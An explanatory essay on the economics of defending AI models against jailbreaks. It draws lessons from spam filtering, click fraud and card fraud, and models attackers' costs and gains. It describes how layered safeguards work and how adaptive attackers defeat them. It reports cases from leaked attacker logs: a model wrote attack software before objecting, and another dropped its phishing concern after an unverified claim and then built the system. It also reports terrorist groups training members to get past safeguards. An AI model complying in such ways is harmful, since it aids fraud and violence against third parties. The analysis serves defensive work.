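# The economics of defending AI models against jailbreaks, with lessons from spam, click fraud and card fraud

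## Spam, click fraud, card fraud and jailbreaks: how each attack works

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model for harm. Companies that run AI models work hard to block jailbreaks, but not all of them expect to block every one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its announcement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any model fully robust against jailbreaks is probably impossible.

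Email providers, advertising networks and card issuers have dealt with problems similar to jailbreaks for decades. Spammers still send billions of messages, bots still click on advertisements, and thieves still shop with other people's card numbers. None of these industries learned to detect every attack, but they kept losses low enough for their services to keep working, largely by focusing on what an attack costs and what it earns. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on how closely jailbreaks resemble the other three attacks, and they are more alike in some respects than in others.

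### Spam

Spam is unsolicited bulk email. Much of it is advertising. Some of it is phishing, which tricks the recipient into handing over a password or card number, and some carries malicious software.

The message is only the visible part of a business. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010 and made over 100 purchases from the shops behind them. In one case, the Grum botnet, a network of hijacked computers, delivered an advertisement for Viagra on 27 October. The link used a web address registered nine days earlier through a Russian registrar. A machine in China looked up the address, a machine in Brazil served the shop's pages, and a payment page hosted in Turkey took the card details. The customer's bank then paid a bank in Baku, and ten days later the pills arrived in a cushioned envelope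 from a supplier in Chennai. Spammers of this kind seldom own the shop. They work on commission, typically 30% to 50% of each sale, and often rent the botnet.

Spam wastes recipients' time, and they lose money if they fall for a phishing message. The defenders are the mailbox providers, such as Google and Microsoft, and the security companies that sell filters to businesses.

### Click fraud and card fraud

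Online advertisers often pay by the click. Suppose an advertiser pays an ad network one dollar for each visitor who clicks on its advertisement. The network places the advertisement on publishers' websites, keeps 30 cents of each dollar and passes 70 cents to the publisher whose page produced the click. A dishonest publisher can then earn money from fake clicks, usually by using bots, which are programs that imitate a person browsing. Publishers can fake views in the same way when advertisers pay by the view. A business may also click on a competitor's advertisements to use up the competitor's budget.

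Advertisers pay for fake visitors, and honest publishers lose income to the fraud. The ad network sees the clicks and does much of the policing, but it also keeps its cut of any fraudulent click that nobody challenges. Advertisers therefore hire outside firms, such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, to check the traffic. These firms report "invalid traffic", which includes fraud but also any other click or view not made by a real person, such as those from harmless programs that index the web.

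Card fraud involves more parties. The cardholder has a card from an issuing bank, and the merchant has an account at an acquiring bank. When the cardholder buys something, as Levchenko and colleagues describe, money moves from the issuing bank to the acquiring bank through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. A fraudster who has obtained the card's details, perhaps by phishing or from a stolen database, places an order in the cardholder's name and resells the goods. Days or weeks later, the cardholder notices the charge and disputes it, and the issuing bank reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback. The network's rules determine whether a bank or the merchant bears the loss.

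Several of these parties share the work of stopping card fraud. The issuing bank approves or declines each payment within moments, the merchant can refuse a suspicious order, and the card network can fine or expel a member bank. They also have better information than defenders against the other attacks, because cardholders have every reason to read their statements and complain about charges they didn't make. An advertiser, by contrast, may never find out which clicks were false.

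### Jailbreaks and the safeguards of a hosted model

People who jailbreak models include hobbyists, paid testers and criminals who want help with a cyberattack. The harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation, such as the company whose systems the attacker breaks into, and that victim may not know that a model was involved. The developer defends the model, but unlike a merchant hit with a chargeback, it does not record a loss when a jailbreak succeeds.

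Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock, and Anthropic classifies them on that basis. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that is very unlikely to be harmful and that its safeguards block only out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours, such as most kinds of help with cyberattacks.

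A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can surround it with several safeguards. The innermost is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. The model's response usually depends only on the current conversation, so attempts the same user made from another account the day before don't affect whether it refuses.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller automated systems around the model that label text as acceptable or not. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. Without the reply to check, it may pass a dangerous question that is worded innocently. An output classifier checks the reply, so disguising the question helps the attacker less. Neither can determine what the user will do with the answer, which matters in a field like cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing.

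Monitoring happens after the user already has the answer. Automated systems and human reviewers examine past conversations, and they can connect requests that looked harmless one at a time, as well as link accounts to each other. The developer can then ban an account based on what the other layers have found, though this stops the attacker only until they open another one. A ban applies to the customer rather than the text, so it draws on whatever the developer knows about the account, such as its history, email address and means of payment.

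Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them. The only defense included in those files is refusal training, which a skilled user can remove by training the model further.

*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives the arithmetic in favour of stacking layers. If each of five layers stops 90% of attacks, and the layers fail independently, then 0.1⁵ of attacks, or 0.001%, get through. This result depends heavily on independence, and two classifiers that learned from similar examples tend to have similar blind spots. If one attack in a hundred uses a disguise that defeats all five layers, at least 1% of attacks succeed, a thousand times the predicted rate. An adaptive attacker, who sees what was blocked and changes method, searches for such disguises. ARI itself cites research that attacked layered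 defences of this kind.

### Why better filters did not end spam

Spam filtering has the longest public record of what happens when a defender relies on recognising bad content. In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham wrote in *A Plan for Spam*, "I think it's possible to stop spam." He thought recognising content would work because spammers could get round any other barrier but still had to deliver their message.

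Earlier filters, including one that Graham spent six months on, used hand-written rules. A simple rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with false positives (legitimate messages blocked by mistake) on 1.2% of his other mail. The last few percent of spam were hard to catch because stricter rules also blocked more legitimate mail.

His replacement let the mail supply the rules. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word appeared in either pile. If a word appears *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones, its spam probability is

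*p* = (*b*/*B*) ÷ (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

The 2 is a deliberate bias against false positives. The formula never goes below 0.01 or above 0.99, and the filter gives a word it has not met before a mildly innocent 0.4. For each new message the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them by a version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

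*P* = (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅) ÷ (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1−*p*₁)(1−*p*₂)…(1−*p*₁₅))

The filter marks a message as spam if its combined spam probability is above 0.9. Two words with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 give a combined probability of 0.9997 if nothing else in the message is evidence against spam. On his own mail, Graham reported fewer than 5 misses per 1,000 spam messages and no false positives. He acknowledged in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that the idea was not new, but the better of two filters from 1998 had caught only 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives.

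Graham got these results against spammers who had not yet encountered his filter. "Spam evolves", he wrote, and he compared most earlier techniques to pesticides that breed resistant insects. He hoped that a filter that kept learning from each user's mail would evolve too, and that spammers would have to water down their sales pitch until hardly anyone responded and they stopped sending.

Spammers found cheaper ways to get past word filters. Some padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail, or broke up incriminating words with punctuation. Palant (2006) complained in *What happened to the promised spam solution* that by November 2006 they were also randomising their text and putting the pitch into images, which leave a word filter little to count. Botnets gave them a supply of fresh sending addresses, so blocking known senders also became less effective.

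*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this contest as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gains one point for each message it labels correctly, loses one for each spam message it lets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it labels as spam. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and, in the simplest version, loses one point for every word added as camouflage. The spammer looks for the changes that would get a message past the filter for the fewest points, and makes them only if they use up fewer points than delivery would gain.

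The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A standard word-based filter, similar to Graham's, missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to twenty words to each message, the filter missed all 481. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that checked whether each innocent-looking message could be spam disguised with as few changes as possible. That filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

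This improvement only brought the filter back to its starting point, with about one spam message in five still getting through. The test also favored the filter, which had information about what the spammer could change, what each change cost and what a delivered message was worth. When the spammer could swap words for synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 spam messages and the improved one missed 164. When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep taking turns, the two never reached an equilibrium. The spammer added the words that looked most innocent, the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam, the spammer dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again.

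The paper's more lasting idea is that spammers have a budget, so a filter they can always beat may still be worth having if beating it costs them enough or forces them to weaken their sales pitch. It is less clear that jailbreakers face a similar tradeoff. A spam message must still persuade a stranger to buy, whereas a jailbreak prompt can be as strange as the attacker likes, provided it gets a useful answer.

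Stricter jailbreak defenses also produce more false positives, much as Graham found when he tightened his spam-filtering rules. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards on the model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

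### Bill Gates's forecast

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told an audience at Davos that "two years from now, spam will be solved," CBS News reported in *Gates*. The remedies he described were mostly economic, though people now remember the remark as misplaced faith in technology. One was a puzzle that only a human could solve. Another was a computation that would be trivial for someone sending a few messages but prohibitively expensive for someone sending millions. The third, his favourite, was a charge that the recipient could collect from an unwelcome sender.

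Spam made up around 60% of email at the time, according to a count by the filtering company Brightmail cited in Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*. The share did not fall when Gates predicted it would. A later Microsoft report, cited in Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*, put it at 97%.

A Microsoft spokesman had given Datamation a softer version of Gates's forecast, in which spam would become "almost an afterthought", and for many users with a good filter that came close to the truth. When the two years were up, Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* reported that spam was still consuming enormous amounts of bandwidth and storage, but that filtering had greatly reduced its effect on daily life.

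### How much gets through now

Spam's share of email has since fallen but remains large. Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of the world's email as spam in 2025, down from its 2015 figure of more than 55%, reported in the World Economic Forum's *Where does the world's spam come from?* (2016). Barracuda, another security company, examined 3.1 billion emails from January 2026 and classed one in three as malicious or unwanted, according to Digiworld's *Barracuda Networks highlights rising email threats in 2026 report* (2026). Both companies sell protection against spam, and each counts only the traffic it sees.

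The best-known figure for the share of spam that reaches inboxes comes from a defender, Google. Its *Email that keeps your private information safe*, an undated product page, claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. At those rates, up to 10,000 unwanted messages a minute could still get through, or about 14 million a day.

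Independent tests make the percentage believable, at least for good commercial products. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports a test of eleven filters on 97,781 spam messages, run over 16 days in May 2026 for the testing firm Virus Bulletin. Eight filters caught between 99.898% and 99.988% of the spam and blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages. The free, open-source version of Rspamd caught 68% of the spam and wrongly blocked 3.3% of the legitimate messages.

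The test results warrant some caution because half of the products' results are private, and the best performers are unlikely to be among them. The sample of legitimate mail is also small. A filter that wrongly blocks one in 400 legitimate messages would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on the 1,177 in the sample.

If 45% of incoming mail is spam and the filter catches 99.9% of it, about one message in 1,200 in the inbox is spam. With the free version of Rspamd, it would be about one in five. Detection therefore matters a great deal, even though it has never stopped all spam. Microsoft (2026) reports that its Defender product also removes malicious messages after they have reached the inbox, and that it accounted for about 96% of such removals between February and April 2026. This is Microsoft's benchmark of its own product, and the 96% doesn't measure how much malicious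 mail got through.

Attacks are increasing even though little spam reaches the inbox. Kaspersky counted 15% more malicious and potentially unwanted attachments in 2025 than in 2024. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2025* (2025) found that recorded spam attacks had more than doubled over 2024. APWG, an industry coalition that collects phishing reports, counted 1,069,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2026, up 10.1% from the first (*Trends Report Q2 2026*, 2026).

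Card fraud has the clearest unit of measurement of the three industries, the basis point, which is one hundredth of one percent, or one cent lost per 100 dollars spent. Worldwide estimates over the past decade have generally stayed below ten cents per 100 dollars. These estimates give an order of magnitude rather than a figure for 2026, but they show that losses are small relative to the volume of payments.

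Advertising has no agreed figure for fraud and invalid traffic. EMARKETER's *AI-powered ad fraud distorts campaign data as invalid traffic hits 40%* reported that invalid traffic stayed between 25% and 28% through 2025, then rose from 26% in January 2026 to 40% in June as operators used AI to imitate human browsing more closely. DoubleVerify put fraud and invalid traffic at 0.5% worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify cuts fraud rate 24% but out-of-geo ads jump 12%*. PPC Land's *Advertisers face 4 times higher MFA rate on mobile web display* reported Integral Ad Science's figures for 2025 as 0.92% to 1.40%, depending on the advertiser's industry.

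Part of the gap comes from what each firm measures. In DoubleVerify's 2025 data on internet-connected television, the fraud rate was below 1% in campaigns that used the company's filtering and 9% in campaigns that did not (PPC Land, *CTV fraud schemes up 140% as AI arms both sides*). TAG, an industry body that certifies advertising companies against fraud, estimated a rate of 10.36% for unprotected channels in Europe in 2023 (*European Fraud Savings Report*, 2025). Both organisations have an interest in showing a wide contrast between protected and unprotected traffic. Even so, 9% and 10% are far below 40%. The trends also differ, since DoubleVerify's rates for 2025 fell by 41% in North America and 45% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (PPC Land, *DoubleVerify ad fraud drops 41% in North America, 45% in EMEA*, 2026).

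The low figures also leave out any bots that the measurement firm fails to recognise, so cleverer bots lower the reported rate. Simple bots get through too. Adalytics, which audits online advertising, found platforms serving advertisements to bots that openly identified themselves as bots and ran from data centres. Many of those platforms had said publicly that they filter out such traffic before an advertisement is sold.

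## Working out what an attacker earns and spends

Most spammers, click fraudsters and card thieves attack for money, and they stop or change method when an attack no longer pays. Whether it pays depends on five quantities:

profit = *n*(*rv* − *c*) − *F*

The attacker makes *n* attempts before someone stops them. A fraction *r* of the attempts succeed, and each success is worth *v*. Each attempt has a marginal cost *c*. The attacker also pays a fixed cost *F* once, for example to find a jailbreak, however often they use it.

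On average, an attempt brings in *rv* and costs *c*. If *rv* is smaller than *c*, the attacker loses money on each attempt, and trying more often only adds to the loss. If *rv* is larger, each attempt contributes *rv* − *c* towards the fixed cost, and the attacker breaks even when

*n* = *F* ÷ (*rv* − *c*)

Suppose a fraudster spends $2,000 finding a jailbreak. Each use costs $1 in fees and time, and one use in 50 leads to a theft worth $100. The average use then earns $2 and leaves $1 after costs, so the fraudster breaks even after 2,000 uses. A defender can change each of the five terms:

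| What the defender does | What changes | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 2,000 |
| Makes jailbreaks harder to find | *F* rises from $2,000 to $4,000 | 4,000 |
| Makes each use more expensive | *c* rises from $1 to $1.50 | 4,000 |
| Makes the theft harder to turn into cash | *v* falls from $100 to $75 | 4,000 |
| Blocks half of the uses that would have succeeded | *r* falls from 2% to 1% | No number is enough |
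| Stops the fraudster after 1,500 uses | *n* is at most 1,500 | 2,000, so the fraudster loses $500 |

Adding fifty cents to the cost of each use hurts this fraudster as much as adding $2,000 to the upfront cost, because their margin is thin. If each theft were worth $10,000, the fraudster would break even after about ten uses, and the extra fifty cents would make almost no difference.

Defenses often change a different term from the one they seem to affect. The main effect of a ban is often to add the price of a replacement account to *c*, even though it looks like a limit on *n*. Repairing a jailbreak cuts *n* and also makes the attacker spend *F* again to find the next one. When other tools could do part of the job, *v* is only the jailbroken model's capability gain, meaning what it lets the attacker do that those tools do not.

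Attackers also decide how hard to look for a jailbreak. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats this as a game in which the defender moves first. The defender can pay to find weaknesses before attackers do, to repair them faster after an attack, or both. The attacker then chooses how hard to search, and the model gives the cheapest mix of defenses that makes searching not worth the effort. In the paper's simulations, faster repair could shorten a compromise without making one less likely. The model is theoretical, and applying it requires estimates of attackers' costs and gains that few defenders have.

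### How thin a spammer's margin was

Spammers do not publish their financial accounts. The hardest of the five quantities for an outsider to estimate was *r*, the chance that a message leads to a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured it in *Spamalytics* (2008) by taking over part of a live spam campaign.

The campaign ran on the Storm botnet, which had three layers. A few master servers issued orders, hijacked computers called proxies passed them on, and other hijacked computers, called workers, sent the mail. Storm infected machines indiscriminately, so the researchers let it infect eight of their own, which became proxies. As orders passed through, they replaced the links in the spam with links to their own copy of the pharmacy that Storm was advertising. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but the checkout button led to an error page. The researchers counted each attempt to check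 out as a sale. They sent no spam themselves, and the workers would have sent the same messages anyway, on orders passed through other proxies.

Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the workers tried to send 347,590,389 pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them. After the researchers removed automated visits, such as those by security companies, they counted 10,522 visits to the shop and 28 attempted purchases, all but one for male-enhancement products. The attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88.

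That makes *r* about one in 12.4 million. The average order was worth $98, and a spammer on a 50% commission would have kept about $49 of it, or just under $4 for every million emails sent. Hiring someone to send a million emails cost a little under $80. At that price, the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 to send and brought in less than $1,400. Kanich and colleagues concluded that hired sending would have had to be 20 times cheaper to make sense.

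Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that the botnet's owners ran the campaign themselves, because the pharmacy spam went to much the same addresses as the messages that spread Storm. The owners would then have paid almost nothing per message. Their main expense would have been the labor of building and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guessed took two or three good programmers. The eight proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers, so the whole campaign might have brought in $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. Half of that would probably have gone to the pharmacy's operators.

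A very small rise in *c* would have ended this business. An extra $4 per million emails, or four ten-thousandths of a cent each, would have used up the commission, and $8 would have used up the pharmacy's share as well. Bill Gates favoured charging senders, and such a charge could therefore have worked at a price too low for ordinary correspondents to notice. But if the spam came from a botnet, the owners of the hijacked computers would have paid the charge.

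Filters had already pushed *r* very low at some mail providers. The researchers added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists and found that fewer than one pharmacy message in 14,000 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. But many smaller mail domains appeared to have no effective filtering at all, and together they held a significant share of the addresses. A spammer who writes to everyone has a return per message that is averaged over both kinds of mailbox, so revenue from the undefended ones helps cover the cost of sending to the rest.

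Twenty-eight sales is a small number, and a campaign with the same underlying success rate could easily have produced between 19 and 40. Even with 40 sales, hired sending would have been 14 times too expensive. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rate to other campaigns. Rates differed greatly even within Storm. In another of its campaigns, which used emails announcing an electronic postcard to get people to install the botnet's software, about one email in 265,000 succeeded. That was some 47 times the pharmacy's rate, perhaps because the recipient did not have to pay for anything. The researchers estimated that such campaigns could bring Storm between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day.

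An attacker who earns little can still do a lot of damage. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam cost society around $100 for every dollar it earned. The true ratio was probably higher, because the estimate compares American costs with worldwide revenue, and revenue is more than profit. The profit formula can help predict whether someone will attack, but *v* measures only what a success is worth to the attacker, so defenders need a separate estimate of the harm.

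### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most people with poor passwords get through the year unharmed, even though a security expert can usually find a weak point in a login system. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) attributes this to the cost of attacking in bulk. An attacker who targets a million strangers has to pay for a million attempts, however few succeed.

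Some people use their dog's name as a bank password. An attacker who knew the dogs' names could get into a few accounts, but finding out a million of them would cost far more than those accounts are worth. Suppose the name opens one account in a thousand and the attacker takes $500 from it. The average attempt earns 50 cents, and five minutes of research per person costs more than that at any wage above $6 an hour. Some accounts would repay the research, but the attacker doesn't know in advance which ones.

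Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, which cost about the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they have to pick victims worth much more than average. This is possible only if a few people hold most of the value and attackers can tell who those people are.

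Attackers also have false positives, namely people they spend effort on who never pay. In 2012 Herley used this to explain why scammers who offer a share of a hidden fortune so often say they are from Nigeria, although the scam is notorious. The emails cost almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long correspondence, which accounts for most of the marginal cost. An implausible story saves the scammer money by putting off sceptics before they reply. Suppose a believable email draws 1,000 replies, each reply takes up $20 of the scammer's time, and ten people eventually pay $2,000 each. The scammer only breaks even. A ridiculous email might draw 50 replies, of which eight lead to payment, and the scammer makes $15,000.

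These calculations depend on human effort being expensive, and AI has made some of it cheap. The computer scientist Kang estimated in 2023 that a person would cost $0.15 to $0.45 to write a personalized scam email, while ChatGPT would cost $0.00064. That is less than a two-hundredth of the price, which makes many targeted attacks scalable. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* describes a similar argument by Carlini and colleagues about software flaws. When an expert needed weeks to find a flaw and write the code to exploit it, attackers did best by targeting programs with millions of users. As that cost falls, thousands of niche programs become worth attacking too. Some attacks that were unprofitable in 2011 may be profitable now, and jailbreaking a model is one way to get the cheap labor they require.

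Florêncio and Herley's reasoning applies to attackers who attack in bulk for profit. Somebody who wants to break into one particular company, or to kill people in one particular place, cares little about what the average attempt earns. That attacker will look for the target's weakest point and may keep going at a loss. How well the formula fits jailbreaks therefore depends on who is attempting them.

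### Jailbreakers who want money

Some of the best recent evidence comes from prompt logs and coding sessions that attackers accidentally left exposed online. Cisco Talos, the research group of the security company Cisco, analysed them in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026). The attackers ranged from novices to experts and mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs overrepresent people who are bad at covering their tracks, and Cisco Talos did not report what share of all attempts succeeded, so the logs cannot be used to calculate *r*. They do show what attackers were trying to earn and what they spent their time on.

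Most of these attackers got models to cooperate without any sophisticated technique, so their *F* was close to zero. Refusals slowed some of them down. One novice, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, was building a tool to knock websites offline. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had written the basic software. A Spanish-speaking attacker who was after cryptocurrency spent a long time trying to persuade one model, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work. For that attacker, jailbreaking the first model was worth only as much as that model's advantage over the second.

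Several people in the logs were running familiar frauds with less labor. One fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, was building a chatbot to talk people out of their money, focused on cryptocurrency. If software can write the replies, answering a skeptic costs pennies, and the scammer has much less reason to put skeptics off with a ridiculous story. Another attacker, probably a French speaker, used AI to build a system that broke into web servers and collected passwords and access keys. Its target list held 9,180 servers, and the files Cisco Talos recovered held data from 54 targets, about one in 170. An attacker can tolerate such a low success rate when software makes the attempts.

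A successful jailbreak does not guarantee a profit. One bulk emailer had tens of millions of records, many of them apparently from other companies' customer lists, and wanted to know which addresses still worked. The model initially described the plan as close to phishing. After the emailer made an unverified claim about where the addresses came from, it stopped objecting, then built and ran most of the system. But none of the emails passed a standard check of the sender's identity, and Gmail began limiting how many it accepted. The email industry's defenses therefore reduced what the emailer gained from getting past the model's safeguards.

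Others wanted bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws. One apparently legitimate researcher had listed the rewards on offer, from $100 to $1,600, and used AI to produce more than 40 findings. Another user, who seemed to be a novice, gave the model little direction and kept telling it to use as few tokens as possible. Developers usually bill by the token, a unit of text, so this user was trying to keep *c* low. Cisco Talos expects such users to swamp bounty programs with poor reports. The harm resembles that of spam, because a report costs the sender almost nothing but takes up an expert's time.

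Ransomware crews, who lock or steal a company's data and demand payment for it, have a much larger *v*. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks for cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000 not to publish it. Williams writes in an opinion piece, *Acting in Self-Defense*, that ransomware attackers typically keep 70% of the payment and the group that supplies the software takes 30%, which would give the attacker $350,000 of a $500,000 ransom. An attacker who spent $1,000 on every attempt would still make money if one attempt in 300 succeeded, so adding $50 to the cost of using a model would hardly matter.

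Resellers pay once to find a jailbreak or remove a model's refusal training, then charge many customers for access and leave the crime to them. Williams puts a subscription to the criminal chatbots FraudGPT and WormGPT at roughly $200 a month. At that price, a reseller who spent $2,000 would recover it from ten customers in the first month, before running costs. The customers also save money, because they pay a monthly fee instead of *F*. Access to ordinary models is also worth stealing. In the Cisco Talos logs, a Chinese-speaking operator tried to use hosted models without enough paid quota.

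### Jailbreakers who want something else

For a spy or a terrorist, *v* is not a sum of money, so there is no break-even point. The attacker has a budget *B* instead, which pays for

*n* = (*B* − *F*) ÷ *c*

attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Suppose an attacker has a budget of $5,000, finding a jailbreak costs $2,000 (*F*), each attempt costs $10 (*c*), and one attempt in a hundred succeeds (*r*). The attacker can afford 300 attempts and has a 95% chance of at least one success. Doubling *c* would make attacks unprofitable for many profit-seekers, but this attacker can still afford 150 attempts and has a 78% chance of success. Cutting *r* to one in a thousand at the original price lowers the chance to 26%, and raising *F* above $5,000 stops the attacker. Making stolen goods harder to sell has no effect, because this attacker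 isn't seeking profit. These differences matter most where one success could cause a catastrophe. The calculation also understates the attacker's chances, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure.

State spies have the largest budgets. Governments pay for intelligence out of public funds, and they may spend far more on a document than anyone would pay for it. Even so, one group evidently found it useful to have an AI model do work cheaply. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that this group, which it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work.

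Hobbyists and researchers mostly spend their own time. They jailbreak models out of curiosity, to build a reputation or to get weaknesses fixed, and sometimes for a reward. Money alone does not always attract them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work in AI safety research, report that some reward programs forbid participants from publishing what they find, and that many jailbreakers prefer to post their findings on the social network X. One skilled user interested in such a program wrote that signing the program's agreement was "a lot to ask."

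People with no criminal intent can therefore change criminals' costs. Research by one of the pair found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, a fraudster can use it without paying *F* and profits from the first attempt if *rv* exceeds *c*.

The most detailed evidence on terrorists comes from 57 interviews that Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-eastern Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that, according to these former members, both of the group's main factions had set up special units to put questions to AI models and pass the answers to commanders. The units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Foreign jihadists supplied laptops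 and taught selected members how to get past safeguards, and one training session involved 30 to 50 people. Users could ask the trainers for help when a model refused, and they switched to another account when a company blocked one.

The interviewees described the benefits as fewer deaths among fighters and better weapons. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former fighter told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Another recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said the group had since learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Others mentioned more powerful explosives.

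These are former members' recollections, and some of what they asked the models for was general information. Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's attacks or test whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards. She also did not claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. ADF Magazine quotes her as saying that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards."

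If the accounts are accurate, the factions shared much of the fixed cost. A few trainers and trained users served a whole organisation, so any commander with a question could benefit from a jailbreak that would have been too difficult for an ordinary fighter. An attacker acting alone has no such help, but may not need it. The German broadcaster DW reported that a 16-year-old wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. He may not have needed a jailbreak to get that help.

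## Counting the attacks that got through

A defender can easily count the attacks it blocks, but it usually needs reports from others, such as cardholders who notice strange charges, to count the ones it missed. Until those reports arrive, a month with few blocked attacks could mean that attackers have given up or that they have found a way past the filter.

### What cardholders report

Card fraud systems check payments twice. An automated check must finish in about a tenth of a second, while the payment goes through. A slower check afterwards raises alerts, and human investigators block the card if they confirm the fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured how long blocking took on a working system. Investigators had blocked only 1% of the compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within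 a day. Most of the others took up to a week or ten days.

Some frauds are discovered only when the cardholder complains. Cardholders generally have 120 days to dispute a payment, and 540 in some cases, such as travel bookings, according to *Dispute timeframes*, a guide from the payments company Adyen. Under the 120-day limit, the number of known frauds for January can keep rising until the end of May.

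In the meantime, a bank can watch for changes in the general pattern of payments. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on about 590,000 transactions. The method detected every simulated change that altered what payments looked like, but it missed all those in which the fraud changed while payments as a whole looked the same, which is what a careful fraudster would aim for.

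The count is never complete, because some cardholders rarely check their statements. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that this makes the bank's data inaccurate, since the bank treats any fraud they overlook as a genuine payment. Surveys can find some of the victims who never complained, but not those who never noticed the fraud. Harrell and Thompson's *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (2023) reports on a US government survey in which 67% of identity theft victims had contacted a card company or bank, and only 7% had told the police.

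Banks also don't find out whether the payments they decline were fraudulent, because a declined payment can't lead to a chargeback. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from delay, because waiting longer doesn't solve it. To find out, the bank has to investigate a sample of the payments it declined.

### What email users report

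Email providers learn about missed spam sooner, because a recipient can press "report spam" as soon as a message arrives. But recipients can only report messages they see. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, a guide for bulk senders, defines a sender's spam rate as the percentage of its messages that reach the inbox and that recipients then mark as spam. If Gmail starts diverting a notorious sender's messages to the spam folder, the rate can suddenly drop to zero.

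Recipients also make mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite studies in which people sorting email got 3% to 7% of it wrong. They also compared two volunteer labels for each message in a collection of 80,476, and the labels differed about 10% of the time. The best filters misclassified less than 0.5% of messages in laboratory tests, so they were more accurate than the people checking them.

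Labeling errors make good filters hard to compare. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will appear to have a rate between 5.5% and 6.5%, while one with a true rate of 1% will appear to have a rate between 5% and 7%. The worse filter could therefore appear better. Cormack and Kołcz warn that labels from a "report spam" button may be even less accurate, because every unreported message counts as legitimate.

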